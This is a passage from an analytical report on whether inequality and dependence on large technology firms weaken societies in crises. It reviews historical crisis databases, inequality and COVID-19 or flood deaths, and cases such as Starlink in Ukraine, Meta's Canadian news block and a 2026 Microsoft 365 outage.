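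Founder control could matter more in an emergency, when someone has to decide overnight whether to give a service away. If a founder owns 10% of a company and spends $1 billion of its money on disaster relief, the founder bears $100 million of the cost and the other shareholders bear $900 million. This makes it cheap for a controlling founder to be generous, but also to refuse help for personal or political reasons, because the other shareholders bear 90% of any lost profit too.

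The evidence that unequal votes keep bad leaders in place is weaker than critics often assume. *CEO Turnover at Dual-Class Firms* found that chief executives of companies with unequal votes stayed for a median of 5.6 years after going public, against 4.4 years at similar companies with equal votes. The difference arose because other firms bought the equal-vote companies more often, and executives still lost their jobs for poor performance. Adams and Ferreira found no difference in tenure, and they consider the research on how unequal votes affect a company's value inconclusive. These averages cover many ordinary companies, and they can't show what would happen if the founder of a company that an army or a hospital depends on made a serious mistake.

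### AI as a means of resilience

AI may offer the largest gains. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) divides resilience into resisting a shock, absorbing it, recovering from it and adapting afterwards. AI can help with all four. It can spot unusual activity on a network, detect an outbreak early, speed up the search for medicines and improve disaster forecasts. It can also rewrite old, insecure software to make it safer. In 2025 Google's Big Sleep, an AI agent that looks for unknown software flaws, foiled an attempt to exploit one.

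Attackers can use the same tools, including programs that help hospitals find security flaws. Bengio and colleagues cite research suggesting that attackers already have the advantage in biology and that AI may increase it. They also found little evidence on how well measures to build resilience against risks from AI itself work in practice.

AI's usefulness in a crisis is a better reason to want capable models than to want concentrated ownership. A health ministry, for example, could watch for outbreaks with an open-weight model on its own computers. The case for large firms is stronger in cyber defence, where a few months' lead over attackers may determine whether a flaw is fixed in time. Some researchers also think fewer developers would mean fewer dangerous races.

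### Is inequality really getting worse?

Some defenders of large technology firms deny that power and wealth are becoming dangerously concentrated. 80,000 Hours, although worried about AI, accepts that global income inequality is falling. Rich owners have also sometimes backed reform, as Morgan and Rockefeller did in the Progressive Era.

The global fall in inequality is good news, but inequality can rise within countries at the same time. For example, if two people in a poor country earn 2 each and two people in a rich country earn 40 and 60, the Gini index for all four is 0.51. If incomes rise to 8 and 16 in the poor country and 40 and 70 in the rich one, the index falls to 0.39, even though inequality has grown within both countries. Kemp and Turchin are concerned with inequality inside a society, so the global trend doesn't rebut their argument. It is better evidence against the claim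 that the growth of technology fortunes has left the world's poor further behind.

### Capacity that a society can't command

A country can rely on its own ambulance service more than on a company's goodwill. A firm that can do twice as much as a public agency but helps in only four emergencies out of ten provides less help on average than an agency that always responds (0.4 × 2 = 0.8). CEPA, a Washington policy institute, recounts that Starlink restored internet access for Ukraine's army after Russia's invasion, but that Musk refused to activate it for an attack near Crimea. Defenders of relying on firms can reply that public capacity isn't guaranteed either, since governments cut budgets and DOGE dismissed staff within weeks. Contracts with penalties can also give a government command over private capacity, provided it can enforce them.

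Depending on a firm may also cause public capacity to decay. Suppose a ministry can handle 100 emergency calls an hour and a firm adds 60. If the ministry then stops training staff and its own capacity shrinks by 5% a year, the two together can handle about 120 calls after ten years and 96 after twenty, which is fewer than if the ministry had kept its staff and never hired the firm. If the firm then leaves, the ministry can handle only 36. A ministry that kept training its staff could avoid this decay and have both its own capacity and the firm's.

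Firms may also help only where it suits them, as Karp and Zamiska's complaint about food-delivery apps suggests. Bengio and colleagues explain that each firm has little reason to pay for resilience because the benefits are spread across society. A safeguard that costs a company $10 million and saves the public $100 million is a bad investment for the company if it gets back only $5 million of the saving. Microsoft and OpenAI's Societal Resilience Fund is worth $2 million, while OpenAI and its partners have pledged $500 billion for the Stargate data centres. The OpenAI Foundation's promise of $25 billion for resilience and other causes is far larger than the fund. Governments can change the incentive by promising to buy such safeguards or by making firms liable for harm.

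### Added or replaced?

How much capacity a firm adds depends on what would have happened without it, so counting the servers or satellite terminals it provides is not enough. Suppose power cuts in one region last 40 hours on average before a firm starts to help and 20 hours afterwards. If they fall from 40 hours to 30 in a similar region without the firm, the firm has probably shortened them by about 10 hours, not 20. Other comparisons would also help to separate the capacity a firm adds from the capacity it replaces.

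| What to check | Sign that the firm added capacity | Sign that it replaced capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Public staff and skills after the contract begins | Steady or growing | Shrinking as the firm's role grows |
| A drill with the firm's service switched off | The agency copes as well as it did before the contract | The agency copes worse than before |
| Other suppliers at the time | Nobody else could have provided the service soon enough | A public or rival service was available or nearly ready |
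| Places the firm serves in an emergency | Poor and remote areas as well as profitable ones | Mainly places that other services already cover |

The drill is the most revealing of these and the easiest to arrange. A health ministry could disconnect its ambulance dispatch from the cloud for an hour on a quiet night, with the company's engineers standing by, and time how long its own staff took to answer calls. For comparison, it would need a record of how its staff performed before the contract, which few ministries think to make.

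## Do unequal societies come through crises worse?

If Kemp and Turchin are right, unequal societies should suffer more when a shock arrives. Researchers have looked for this pattern in the records of past states and in deaths from COVID-19, floods and earthquakes. The link is fairly clear for floods, weak for COVID-19, and largely untested for the collapse of states.

### How CrisisDB records past crises

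Studies of collapse tend to return to a few famous cases, such as the fall of Rome. To avoid this, Turchin and his colleagues built the Crisis Database (CrisisDB), which Hoyer, Holder and colleagues (2025) describe in *All Crises are Unhappy in Their Own Way*. The database covers 168 crises from prehistoric times to the industrial age, in societies of many sizes and regions. FJehn (2024), summarizing an early version of the paper in *What factors allow societies to survive a crisis?*, writes that the team began with 250 candidates suggested by historians and the literature and dropped those whose records were too thin.

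The team defines a crisis as a period when unrest, failing institutions or political instability appear to be growing compared with the previous 50 years or so, which means a society can have a crisis without a disaster. The researchers measure each crisis's severity by counting how many of 15 possible outcomes occurred, such as civil war, an epidemic or a loss of population. France during its sixteenth-century wars of religion scores near the top, with civil wars, massacres, famine, a murdered king and more than three million deaths. The Phoenician city-states score near the bottom because they came through the collapse of the Bronze Age almost unharmed.

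Simply adding up the outcomes gives the murder of a ruler as much weight as a civil war. It also makes short crises look less severe, since long ones leave more time for outcomes to occur. The median crisis lasted 22 years, but some lasted less than one year and others more than 200. An epidemic counts as an outcome even though it may have caused the crisis. These choices matter more for comparing how well societies responded to crises than for describing the crises.

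About half of the crises included a civil war, and only about 5% ended in some kind of collapse. The outcomes were uncorrelated with one another. In the 2024 preprint, Hoyer, Holder and colleagues report that a society's territory, religion, administrative size and place in history were poor predictors of these outcomes. Inequality is not among the predictors they name, so this result neither supports nor refutes the claim that inequality makes crises worse. Turchin, a co-author of the preprint, has proposed that states rise and fall in cycles. FJehn counts the data against this idea because states did not tend to end with a major crisis.

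### Four societies that escaped the worst

In *Crises Averted* (2025), Hoyer, Whitehouse and colleagues examine four societies from the database that showed signs of serious trouble but came through with fairly mild outcomes.

| Society and the authors' dates | Public finances | Main reforms | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early Roman Republic, 494–287 BC | Little sign of distress, but poor records | Debt relief, land for citizens, officials to represent commoners | Over a century without major popular unrest, then civil wars |
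| England, 1819–1838 | Minor distress | Wider voting rights, labour laws, welfare | No revolution |
| Russia, 1855–1881 | Growing distress after the Crimean War | End of serfdom, new courts, more schooling | The tsar's assassination in 1881, revolution in 1917 |
| United States, 1914–1939 | Low debt, but also low revenue | Labour protections, income tax, pensions | Low unrest until the 1970s |

In England, the period begins with the Peterloo Massacre of 1819, when cavalry in Manchester charged a crowd demanding parliamentary reform. In 1832 Parliament gave the vote to smaller landowners and some townspeople. In 1838 working-class campaigners published the People's Charter, which demanded the vote for all men and five other changes to elections. Parliament repealed the Corn Laws in 1846, ending tariffs that had raised the price of bread, and gave many urban working men the vote in 1867.

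The case of England shows how much the results depend on how researchers code events. The paper dates the end of the crisis to 1838, the year the Charter appeared, although it also records nationwide strikes in 1842 and riots in 1848. Parliament rejected petitions for the Charter three times. The paper describes the Poor Law of 1834 as an attempt to increase support for people who couldn't work, but historians generally regard it as a harsh measure to cut costs by sending the poor to workhouses. A researcher who coded that law as repression would judge the elite less enlightened.

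The American dates are unusual too. Historians usually place the Progressive Era between the 1890s and the First World War, and some of its reforms came before the authors' starting date of 1914. Theodore Roosevelt's government mediated a coal strike in 1902, and a 1908 law helped injured railway workers claim compensation. Relative wages were already rising by then. Some of the industrialists accepted reform late or only in part. John D. Rockefeller Jr. accepted elected worker representatives after the violence at his family's Colorado mines in 1913 and 1914. Henry Ford doubled his workers' pay but always opposed unions.

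Some of the changes that eased the pressure were unjust. Congress restricted immigration in 1924, which limited competition for jobs, and leading universities tightened admissions, largely on grounds of class and ethnicity. According to Turchin's theory, fewer graduates meant fewer frustrated rivals for high office. During the Depression, Franklin Roosevelt's government added public works, unemployment insurance and a legal right to bargain collectively.

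Hoyer and colleagues conclude that these societies escaped because enough powerful people saw the danger early and gave up some of their advantages, and because the state could carry out broad reforms. They also offer a gloomier explanation. All four had gained territory by conquest, Rome and England could send people abroad, and foreign enemies gave elites a reason to keep ordinary people loyal. Rome's nobles, for instance, needed commoners as soldiers. Neither emigration nor empire alone can explain England's stability, since Ireland had more emigration for its size and more unrest, and France and Spain had colonies but still had revolutions.

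Public finances are another possible explanation, because low fiscal distress keeps Turchin's whole index low. Russia had the clearest fiscal distress of the four and the shortest relief, and the others may have faced less pressure to begin with. The authors accept this possibility but did not calculate the index for all four. Goldstone's earlier calculation, however, shows high stress in England.

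The larger problem is that they chose the four cases because things had turned out well. Suppose 100 societies are in trouble, 40 of them reform, and one in ten escapes disaster whether it reforms or not. Four reformers and six others escape. Anyone who studied only the four reformers would find reform in every case and might conclude that reform had saved them. A proper test would also have to include the 36 that reformed and suffered anyway. Averted crises are also hard to find because, as an article on Resilience explains, an event that did not happen leaves little mark on history.

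FJehn reports no correlation across the full database between a crisis's severity and the amount of reform that followed, which gives no simple support for the idea that reform makes crises milder. Reform may make little difference, or it may soften some crises while severe crises force other governments to reform, so that the two effects cancel out. Reform followed 65% of the crises that included a revolution and 23% of those that did not.

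### Egypt and England after the Black Death

In their 2026 policy paper, Hoyer and colleagues contrast the reformers with fourteenth-century Egypt, which was ruled by a military elite called the Mamluks. Floods ruined food supplies and the plague killed much of the population, but the government spent heavily on monuments to its rulers instead of on relief. Civil war broke out and assassins killed the sultan.

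The authors are wrong to add that the Mamluk empire collapsed not long afterwards. It survived until the Ottomans conquered it in 1517, some 170 years after the plague reached Egypt. The Russian monarchy, one of the four success stories, lasted only 56 years after it abolished serfdom. A state's survival is a poor measure of how well its society came through a crisis, because a state can last a long time while most of its people live badly.

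According to FJehn, the database research also compares Egypt with England, where the same plague led to a fairer distribution of wealth and more rights for workers. But in 1351 England's Parliament passed the Statute of Labourers, which tried to hold wages at their level before the plague. Wages rose anyway, because so many workers had died that the survivors could leave for employers who paid more. English workers gained more from their bargaining power than from the foresight of the elite.

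### Catastrophes reduce inequality

Walter Scheidel, a historian at Stanford, argues in *The Great Leveler* (2017) that large falls in inequality have nearly always followed mass warfare, revolution, state collapse or plague. Governments fighting a mass war tax the rich heavily, revolutionaries seize property, elites lose their offices and rents when a state collapses, and plague makes workers scarce. Inequality usually rises again during long periods of peace.

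This makes high inequality before a collapse hard to interpret. Suppose a state has a 1% chance of collapsing each year, whatever its level of inequality, and that inequality rises in each peaceful year and falls sharply when the state collapses. The pattern Kemp's case depends on, inequality rising before each collapse, would then appear even though inequality caused none of them.

A better test would compare the risk of collapse in the following year between states with a Gini index of 0.6 and states with an index of 0.4. The states should be about the same age, because inequality and the risk of collapse may both rise as a state gets older. Few ancient states left records good enough for this comparison.

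Scheidel's argument also makes the United States a weaker example of peaceful reform. The country raised taxes sharply in the First World War and again in the Second, so war may be much of the reason society became more equal afterward. Hoyer and colleagues agree that the first war encouraged higher taxes and public spending, but note that wages had begun to recover before the country entered it.

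### Inequality and deaths from COVID-19

COVID-19 reached almost every country within a few months, which makes countries' responses much easier to compare. In *Income inequality and pandemics* (2023), Ataguba, Birungi and colleagues compared countries' Gini indices with their excess deaths in 2020 and 2021. Excess deaths are deaths above the number expected from earlier years, so the count includes people who died of the virus without a diagnosis.

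The raw data showed no positive link between inequality and deaths, probably partly because many very unequal countries have young populations and the virus mainly killed old people. A link appeared once the researchers controlled for health spending per person, region and whether a country was rich or poor. Their table gives a regression coefficient of 246 on the Gini index for 171 countries, but the abstract mentions only 151.

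That coefficient is the predicted difference in excess deaths per 100,000 people between a country with perfect equality and one where a single person receives all the income. No real countries differ by nearly that much. For a more realistic difference of 0.05, the sum is:

0.05 × 246.3 = 12.3 excess deaths per 100,000

In a country of 10 million people, this is about 1,230 deaths. The countries averaged 73 excess deaths per 100,000, so the difference would matter if it were real. But the standard error is 110, which gives a 95% range of about 1.5 to 23 deaths per 100,000, or 150 to 2,300 deaths in the same country.

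The researchers also estimated that a 25% fall in inequality would lead to 35 fewer deaths per 100,000, with a 95% range from 81 fewer to 10 more, so they could not distinguish the effect from zero. This is the earlier result in another form, since a quarter of the average Gini index of 0.573 is 0.143, and 0.143 × 246.3 is about 35. Only the uncertainty differs, because the researchers calculated it in two ways. For the 25% cut, they repeated the analysis on 500 random samples of their own data, a method called bootstrapping, which gave a margin of error almost 50% larger. The finding is weak evidence because it passes one standard check and fails another.

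The same study found a much stronger link with HIV. A Gini index 0.05 higher was associated with about 37% more new infections the following year, or 26% more outside Africa. But each country appears in the data up to 22 times, which can make a result look more certain than it is. Botswana and Namibia, the most unequal countries in the data, are also in the region with the world's worst HIV epidemic, and inequality is only one of several possible reasons the epidemic is so severe there.

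The most obvious omission from the COVID-19 analysis is age. *Covid-19 related excess mortality* (Madden, 2026) calculates what excess deaths from 2020 to 2022 would have been if every country had the same mix of ages. Its 32 countries are mostly rich and were chosen because data were available. The rank correlation between excess deaths and the Gini index was only 0.11, which is not statistically significant. The correlation between excess deaths and output per person was −0.69, so richer countries generally had fewer excess deaths, although this pattern faded among the richest.

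Slovakia had very low inequality and many excess deaths, as did several other formerly communist countries. Chile, Israel and the United States were much more unequal but had fewer excess deaths than Bulgaria or Lithuania. With only 32 countries, however, Madden's result is consistent with a true correlation between about −0.25 and 0.44, so it rules out a strong link in this group but not the modest one that Ataguba and colleagues estimated.

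### Does trust matter more?

Inequality might cost lives by making people less willing to trust their government or one another. Casey (2023), in *Covid-19*, compared recorded deaths in 35 mainly rich countries up to mid-November 2020. Considered separately, trust in government accounted for 22% of the variation in deaths and income inequality for 14%. A Gini index 0.05 higher was associated with about 12 more deaths per 100,000. That is close to the figure from Ataguba and colleagues, but Casey's covers a shorter period and isn't adjusted for other factors. Greater trust in government was still associated with fewer deaths when other factors were included, but the association weakened as the pandemic went on. Casey found little sign that authoritarian governments had done better.

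Trust can also do harm. Casey cites a study of 107 countries in which higher trust between people was associated with more deaths, perhaps because people who trusted each other mixed more freely and took fewer precautions.

*Social trust and COVID-19 mortality in the United States* (Marziali, Hogg and colleagues, 2024) compared 374 American counties. Counties where more people said that others could be trusted had fewer deaths, after allowing for income, age, politics and inequality. Inequality was more strongly linked to deaths than trust was: a county with one standard deviation more inequality had about 39 more deaths per 100,000, while one with one standard deviation more trust had about 7 fewer. Part of the gap may come from poor measurement of trust, because the researchers had an average of only 29 survey answers per county, collected over 16 years.

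| Study | Places | Deaths counted | Link with income inequality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ataguba and colleagues | 171 countries | Excess deaths, 2020–2021 | None in the raw data; positive but fragile with controls |
| Madden | 32 mostly rich countries | Excess deaths adjusted for age, 2020–2022 | Too weak to distinguish from zero |
| Casey | 35 mainly rich countries | Recorded COVID-19 deaths to November 2020 | Positive before controls |
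| Marziali and colleagues | 374 American counties | Recorded COVID-19 deaths to October 2021 | Positive with controls |

The American result is useful because all the counties had the same federal government and similar records. But unequal counties may differ from more equal ones in other ways, such as how crowded their housing was or how many people had jobs that kept them from staying at home.

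The effects of trust and inequality are also hard to separate. If inequality reduces trust and low trust leads to more deaths, a study that holds trust constant will understate the harm inequality does. But competent governments may both earn trust and reduce inequality, in which case their competence could explain why trusting, equal countries did well.

### Floods and earthquakes

In 2005, the economist Matthew Kahn published one of the best-known studies of disaster deaths, using data from 73 countries between 1980 and 2002. Rich countries had as many natural disasters as poor ones but far fewer deaths from them. Kahn estimated that if a country of 100 million people raised its output per person from $2,000 to $14,000, it would have about 760 fewer disaster deaths a year. Democracies and countries with better institutions also had fewer deaths. Kahn's main findings are about wealth and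 government, so they support Kemp's case for democracy more directly than his case against inequality.

In the same year, Nejat Anbarci, Monica Escaleras and Charles Register tested inequality more directly. They studied 269 large earthquakes and found more deaths in more unequal countries. They suggested that the rich can pay for their own safe buildings, while the poor can't afford their share of measures that would protect everyone, so the country never agrees on them. Kemp's oligarchs, who shield themselves and put off reform, would produce much the same result.

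Sara Lindersson and colleagues published a larger test in 2023, covering 573 major floods in 67 middle-income and rich countries between 1990 and 2018. Unequal countries had more flood deaths, even after the researchers allowed for output per person and the number of people in the flooded areas. Higher output no longer appeared to reduce deaths once they had allowed for inequality and exposure. Madden found that output mattered for COVID-19 but inequality did not.

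The type of shock may explain the difference. Floods often kill people who live in weak houses on cheap, low-lying land, and an unequal country may have more such people than an equal country with the same average income. COVID-19 mainly killed old people, and rich, fairly equal countries have many of them. Hoyer, Bennett and colleagues (2023) similarly argue in *Navigating polycrisis* that the effects of past floods and droughts depended on institutions that had formed over decades or centuries.

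These disaster studies compare countries that differ in many ways, so none can show that a country would save lives by reducing inequality. The flood study is still the best support for Kemp's general claim, because it measures inequality directly, covers many disasters and accounts for how many people each one threatened.

### Two workshops in London

*Identifying and mitigating the risks of wealth inequality in the UK*, by Snell, Mitchell and colleagues, describes a November 2024 workshop where King's College London and the Fairness Foundation, which campaigns to reduce inequality in Britain, consulted 25 experts from politics, government, universities, business and charities. In a quick poll, every participant said it was plausible that British society would collapse within ten years with the widening wealth gap as one of the main causes.

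This is a loose judgement, because someone who puts the chance of collapse at 2% and someone who puts it at 40% could both call it plausible. The organisers chose the participants, who answered in a room together, whereas the Delphi study of AI risks used anonymous answers and asked for probabilities. In one exercise, the participants had to assume that British society would collapse and work out how it might happen, which can make an unlikely event feel likely.

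The workshop also produced evidence against a simple link between wealth inequality and collapse. Participants noted that Finland and other Nordic countries have high wealth inequality but low income inequality, strong public services and a good standard of living for people with little wealth. In Britain, the richest tenth have owned about 60% of the wealth for decades, although the gap in pounds between the richest and poorest households grew by half between 2011 and 2019. If collapse depended on the share of wealth owned by the rich, Britain's risk should have changed little.

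A second workshop in June 2025, King's College London's *Inequality Knocks Again*, asked 25 experts how wealth inequality affects Britain's ability to cope with extreme heat. More than 1,000 people died in England and Wales in the heatwave of July 2022, when the temperature reached 40°C for the first time. The workshop's question is much easier to test than whether society will collapse. Researchers could compare deaths among people of the same age in equally hot neighbourhoods to see whether those who could not afford to cool or insulate their homes were more likely to die.

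### From national inequality to technology firms

None of these studies measures the power of technology companies. They measure the distribution of income or wealth within a country or county, and the Gini index barely registers a single enormous fortune. If one person receives a share *s* of a country's income, and the index for everyone else is *G*, the index for the whole country is approximately:

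*s* + (1 − *s*)*G*

Suppose *G* is 0.40 and a founder receives 1% of all the income in the country, which is far more than almost anyone does. The index rises to 0.406. Based on the coefficient from Ataguba and colleagues, that increase would mean about 1.5 more excess deaths per 100,000 people in a pandemic. The calculation leaves out what worries critics of technology firms, such as the founder's influence over ministers or control of a network that hospitals need. Naudé's comparison of billionaires with democracy scores doesn't show how such power affects a crisis either, because it includes no measure of how countries coped with one.

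A direct test would have to measure dependence, for example by recording how many of a country's emergency services rely on one supplier, whether they have a backup, and who can overrule the supplier's managers. Researchers could then compare how long services took to recover from similar outages, adjusting for national income and the quality of government. The usual inequality figures, such as the Gini index, would help little in the ambulance case. The cloud company's owners live abroad, so their wealth could double without changing the index in the country that depends on them.

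## What technology firms have done in real emergencies

Recent emergencies show what happens when a hospital or an army depends on one supplier, which national averages can't show. Technology firms have provided satellite links in a war, blocked news during wildfires, improved hurricane forecasts, had email outages across much of the world, and found security flaws faster than anyone could fix them. In each case it helps to ask what the firm supplied, who else could have supplied it, who made the decisions, and what happened when the firm and the public wanted different things.

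### Starlink and Microsoft in Ukraine

About an hour before Russia's ground invasion began on 24 February 2022, a Russian cyberattack disabled the Viasat satellite network, which the Ukrainian army and government used. SpaceX's Starlink terminals began to arrive within days. Serhii Demediuk, who coordinated Ukraine's cyber defence during the invasion, co-wrote *The Illusion of Sovereignty* (Andreichyn and Demediuk, 2026), which criticises SpaceX severely but still calls Starlink a lifeline in the opening weeks. No other network could have taken Starlink's place that month, since its closest rival, OneWeb, had not finished launching its satellites. On the ground, though, Ukraine had thousands of small internet providers, so Russia could not cut the country off by attacking any one of them.

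Microsoft's help was easier to replace. Hours before the invasion, its analysts found destructive software on Ukrainian networks, and the company says that within three hours it had updated its antivirus program to detect it. The Slovak security firm ESET found the same software independently. Ukraine's parliament had just changed the law to let ministries store data abroad, and Microsoft and Amazon copied government records to data centres outside the country. *Private Tech Companies, the State, and the New Character of War* (Bienvenue, Kelton and colleagues, 2025) counts at least 18 American technology companies helping Ukraine's army or civilians by February 2024.

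Outsiders can't easily tell how many attacks Microsoft stopped, because most of the published evidence comes from Microsoft. Ukraine's networks were still compromised afterwards. Demediuk estimates that as many as 2,500 hidden access points may have remained in early 2026.

### The disputes over Starlink coverage

In September 2022 Ukraine planned to attack the Russian fleet at Sevastopol, in occupied Crimea, with explosive boats steered through Starlink. Walter Isaacson's biography of Elon Musk at first stated that Musk had told engineers to switch off coverage near the coast. Isaacson later corrected this, saying that coverage there had never been on and that Musk had refused a Ukrainian request to extend it. Musk confirms the refusal and says that agreeing would have made SpaceX complicit in a major act of war. The refusal is well established, but Isaacson, the main source for the claim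 that Musk cut off an attack already under way, has withdrawn that claim.

Events on the southern front that autumn are more contested. Andreichyn and Demediuk write that Ukrainian assault troops suddenly lost Starlink as they advanced past a certain line, and that commanders had to drive to the front to get within radio range. They blame deliberate geofencing, a software limit on where terminals work, and say that one man's decision caused many Ukrainian deaths. They offer no casualty figures or SpaceX records. Reuters reported in 2025 that Musk had ordered engineers to cut coverage in areas that included Kherson, and SpaceX called the report inaccurate. Alternatively, SpaceX may have been blocking service in Russian-held territory to keep Russian troops from using it, and its map may have lagged behind the Ukrainian advance. Even then, a company would have set the limit on where the soldiers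 could use Starlink, and their commanders could not have changed it.

SpaceX was providing emergency help and had no defence contract with Ukraine or other binding obligations, so Ukraine had little recourse. An American official described the position as "living off [Elon Musk's] good graces". In June 2023 the US Defense Department bought Starlink service for Ukraine, on terms it did not publish.

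By early 2026 Russian troops were also using Starlink, through thousands of smuggled terminals. The Insider reports evidence of such use as early as 2024. Mounting a terminal on a drone let the pilot steer from far away and made the drone much harder to jam. According to the Institute for the Study of War, a Washington research group, this extended the range at which Russian drones could threaten Ukrainian supply lines.

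This time Ukraine and SpaceX wanted the same thing and acted together. By 31 January terminals no longer worked above 90 kilometres an hour, a speed many long-range drones exceed. Ukraine then drew up a list of approved terminals, which soldiers registered through the army's software and civilians through public service centres. On 5 February SpaceX cut off unlisted terminals, according to OSW (2026), a research institute in Warsaw. TechSpot reports that Musk had already written on 1 February that the company's steps seemed to have worked.

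Ukraine's defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, called the result of the Starlink block a catastrophe for the Russians and said their command of troops had collapsed, according to UNN's *Starlink terminals on the "whitelist" are working*. A General Staff source quoted in bne IntelliNews' *Ukraine says Russian frontline activity drops after Starlink terminals blocked* (2026) more cautiously reported fewer attacks in some areas. Both had reason to exaggerate the effect. OSW reported that Russian troops took more of Kostiantynivka and recaptured parts of Kupiansk during the same period. Some Ukrainian units also had problems because they had been slow to register privately obtained terminals.

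The list gave Ukraine's government a formal say in which terminals work, something it lacked in 2022. But SpaceX still runs the network, and an effective block came about two years after the first evidence of Russian use.

### Meta's news block and Canada's wildfires

In June 2023 Canada's parliament passed the Online News Act, which requires the largest platforms to negotiate payments to news organisations. It applied only to Google and Meta, and both called it a "link tax". Meta argued that publishers chose to post their stories and gained readers by doing so, and that news made up less than 3% of what people saw on Facebook. Google eventually agreed to pay C$100 million a year. Meta instead removed all news from Facebook and Instagram in Canada by 9 August.

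A week later, officials ordered the evacuation of Yellowknife, a northern city of about 20,000 people, as a wildfire approached. Prime Minister Justin Trudeau called on Meta to restore news, but the company kept the block. It replied that government and emergency service pages were still up and that people could use its Safety Check tool to tell friends they were safe. Residents could read an official evacuation order on Facebook but could not follow a link to a local reporter's story about conditions on the road out.

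The most detailed figures come from the Media Ecosystem Observatory's *Old News, New Reality* (2024), which studied Canadian news outlets' social media accounts, identified by hand. It compared the outlets' engagement (reactions, comments and shares) from 26 May to 19 June 2023 with the same dates in 2024. Engagement fell by 85% on Facebook and Instagram, and by 43% across the five platforms in the study. Of 713 local outlets that had been active on social media, 212 had stopped posting.

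The researchers also estimated that Canadians saw 11 million fewer news items a day, about 5 million on Facebook and 6 million on Instagram. They could not count views directly, so they multiplied the lost engagements by ratios from American studies, which found 18 views per engagement on Facebook and 57 on Instagram. The Facebook figure thus represents about 280,000 lost engagements a day. If Canadians viewed half as many posts per engagement, the loss of views would be half as large. The 85% figure doesn't depend on these ratios.

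The result depends on the dates compared. Large fires were already burning near Halifax and in Quebec in the earlier period, which may have made Canadians unusually interested in news and exaggerated the later drop. The study also didn't compare Canada with a similar country that had no block. Part of the Observatory's money comes from Canadian Heritage, the department responsible for the Online News Act, though the researchers describe their method openly.

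Some news still appeared on Meta's platforms after the block. In a July 2024 survey of 1,463 adults, 36% of people who used the platforms said they had recently seen news there. In political groups, screenshots of news articles tripled within four months of the block. But only 22% of Canadians knew that Meta was blocking news. In an emergency, this lack of awareness could matter more than the block itself, because people who don't know that news is missing have less reason to look for it elsewhere.

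Nobody has shown that Meta's block injured anyone or delayed anyone's escape. Radio, television, news websites and the national system of phone alerts worked without Meta. The case is stronger evidence that the company controlled the decision, since a prime minister asked it to change its policy during a disaster and it was free to refuse.

### Google's hurricane forecasts

The US National Hurricane Center, a public agency, has used AI models since June 2025, including one from Google DeepMind. AFP's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026) reports that this model's three-day forecasts are on average as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts, and that the centre ranks it among its best tools. Officials can therefore have about one more day to plan an evacuation with the same confidence in the forecast.

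The hurricane specialist Michael Lowry compared the model with the centre's official forecasts in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (2026). Up to 6 September 2026, the model had predicted storms' paths more accurately, by as much as 30% five days ahead, and their strength about as well. These figures cover only the first part of the Atlantic season, which usually peaks around 10 September. The comparison did not measure whether people acted on the forecasts.

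Hurricane Melissa, in October 2025, shows how the centre uses the model. About 40 of the model's 50 runs predicted that the storm would reach category 5, the strongest class, near Jamaica. Philippe Papin, the forecaster on duty and the public official who signed the forecast, weighed the runs against other evidence. He predicted rapid strengthening to category 4 and wrote that he was not yet ready to go higher. Melissa struck Jamaica as a category 5 hurricane, as most of the runs had predicted.

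If Google withdrew the model, the centre's forecasts would get worse, but the centre could still warn people. It would still have satellites, aircraft that fly into storms, conventional physics-based models, and AI models from the European weather centre. The American weather agency introduced its own global AI model in December 2025, building on an earlier design that Google published. Google also depends on the public agencies, because its model was trained on decades of their records and needs their current observations to start each forecast.

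So far Google and the centre have had no reason to quarrel, because sharing forecasts costs Google little and brings it good publicity. Their interests would diverge if Google began to charge a high price or kept its best forecasts for customers such as insurers and energy traders.

### The Microsoft outage of November 2026

On 12 November 2026, Outlook, Teams and other Microsoft 365 services failed in 74 countries and territories for nearly 24 hours, according to Kerravala (2026) in *Six days, six outages*. The cause was a July update to Microsoft's gateway servers, which stand between users and services such as email. Constantin (2026) explains in *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug* that the update contained a flaw involving locks. A lock makes a computer's processor cores take turns using something they share, so more cores can mean a longer queue. Microsoft's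 load tests had focused on weaker machines with fewer cores and missed the problem.

The flaw lay dormant for more than three months, until three things happened at once. Planned maintenance had reduced the number of working servers, Teams traffic moved to the gateways that handled email, and North America reached its busiest hours. Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) describes this combination as normal and blames the flaw for turning it into a failure. (In its preliminary report, the company had attributed the missing servers to an unrelated issue the day before.)

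Nearly 14% of the gateways' capacity was missing, so each remaining server had to carry about 16% more traffic (1 / 0.86 = 1.16) even before the Teams traffic arrived. To protect users when a server froze, the system sent that server's traffic to the next healthy one, which then froze too. Within two hours, more than 80% of the servers had stopped responding.

Repairs were slow because waiting traffic overwhelmed the servers again as soon as they restarted. The flaw was months old, so Microsoft's usual tools for undoing a recent change were little use, and engineers had to write a new update.

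*Microsoft Outage Raises Questions Over UK Control of Critical Digital Infrastructure* (Breese, 2026) reports that almost all the trusts that run National Health Service (NHS) hospitals in Britain lost email. Some staff went back to paper records, and hospitals cancelled some appointments and operations, including caesareans. Police forces could not receive crime reports online, and courts postponed cases. Pharmacies lost access to the NHS email they use to contact doctors, according to *UK pharmacies hit by Microsoft outage* (Marshall, 2026).

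Emergency care was disrupted much less. The minister Ian Murray told Parliament that emergency departments had stayed open, though he admitted that a longer outage could have been more serious. He had an interest in reassuring people, but a union official who described a grave impact on the health service also thought urgent treatment was safe, according to CR Hoy's *Caída de Microsoft causa “grave impacto” en servicio de salud británico (sindicato)* (2026). Caffrey's *Microsoft outage disrupts Valley agencies, but emergency services continue* (2026) reports that emergency crews around Phoenix, Arizona, kept answering calls while their departments lost email. Dispatch probably did not run on the software that failed. A cloud outage that stopped ambulance dispatch would be far more dangerous than one that stopped managers' email.

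*NHS among UK services impacted by global Microsoft outage* (Lowden and Pye, 2026) reports that the English, Scottish and Welsh health services all have contracts with Microsoft, while Northern Ireland's does not rely mainly on the company. Researchers could test whether a different supplier helps by comparing how many operations hospitals in each place cancelled on 13 November.

Dependence alone was enough to cause the damage, since Microsoft wanted its service back as much as its customers did. Public agencies are also vulnerable. The day after Microsoft's outage began, a telecommunications failure at American air traffic control centres led airlines to cancel 12,462 flights. Kerravala lists four more large failures within the same six days, none of them a cyberattack. Haranas (2026), in *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026*, attributes most of the year's major cloud outages to software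 bugs, hardware limits and cooling problems.

### Britain's Critical Third Parties regime

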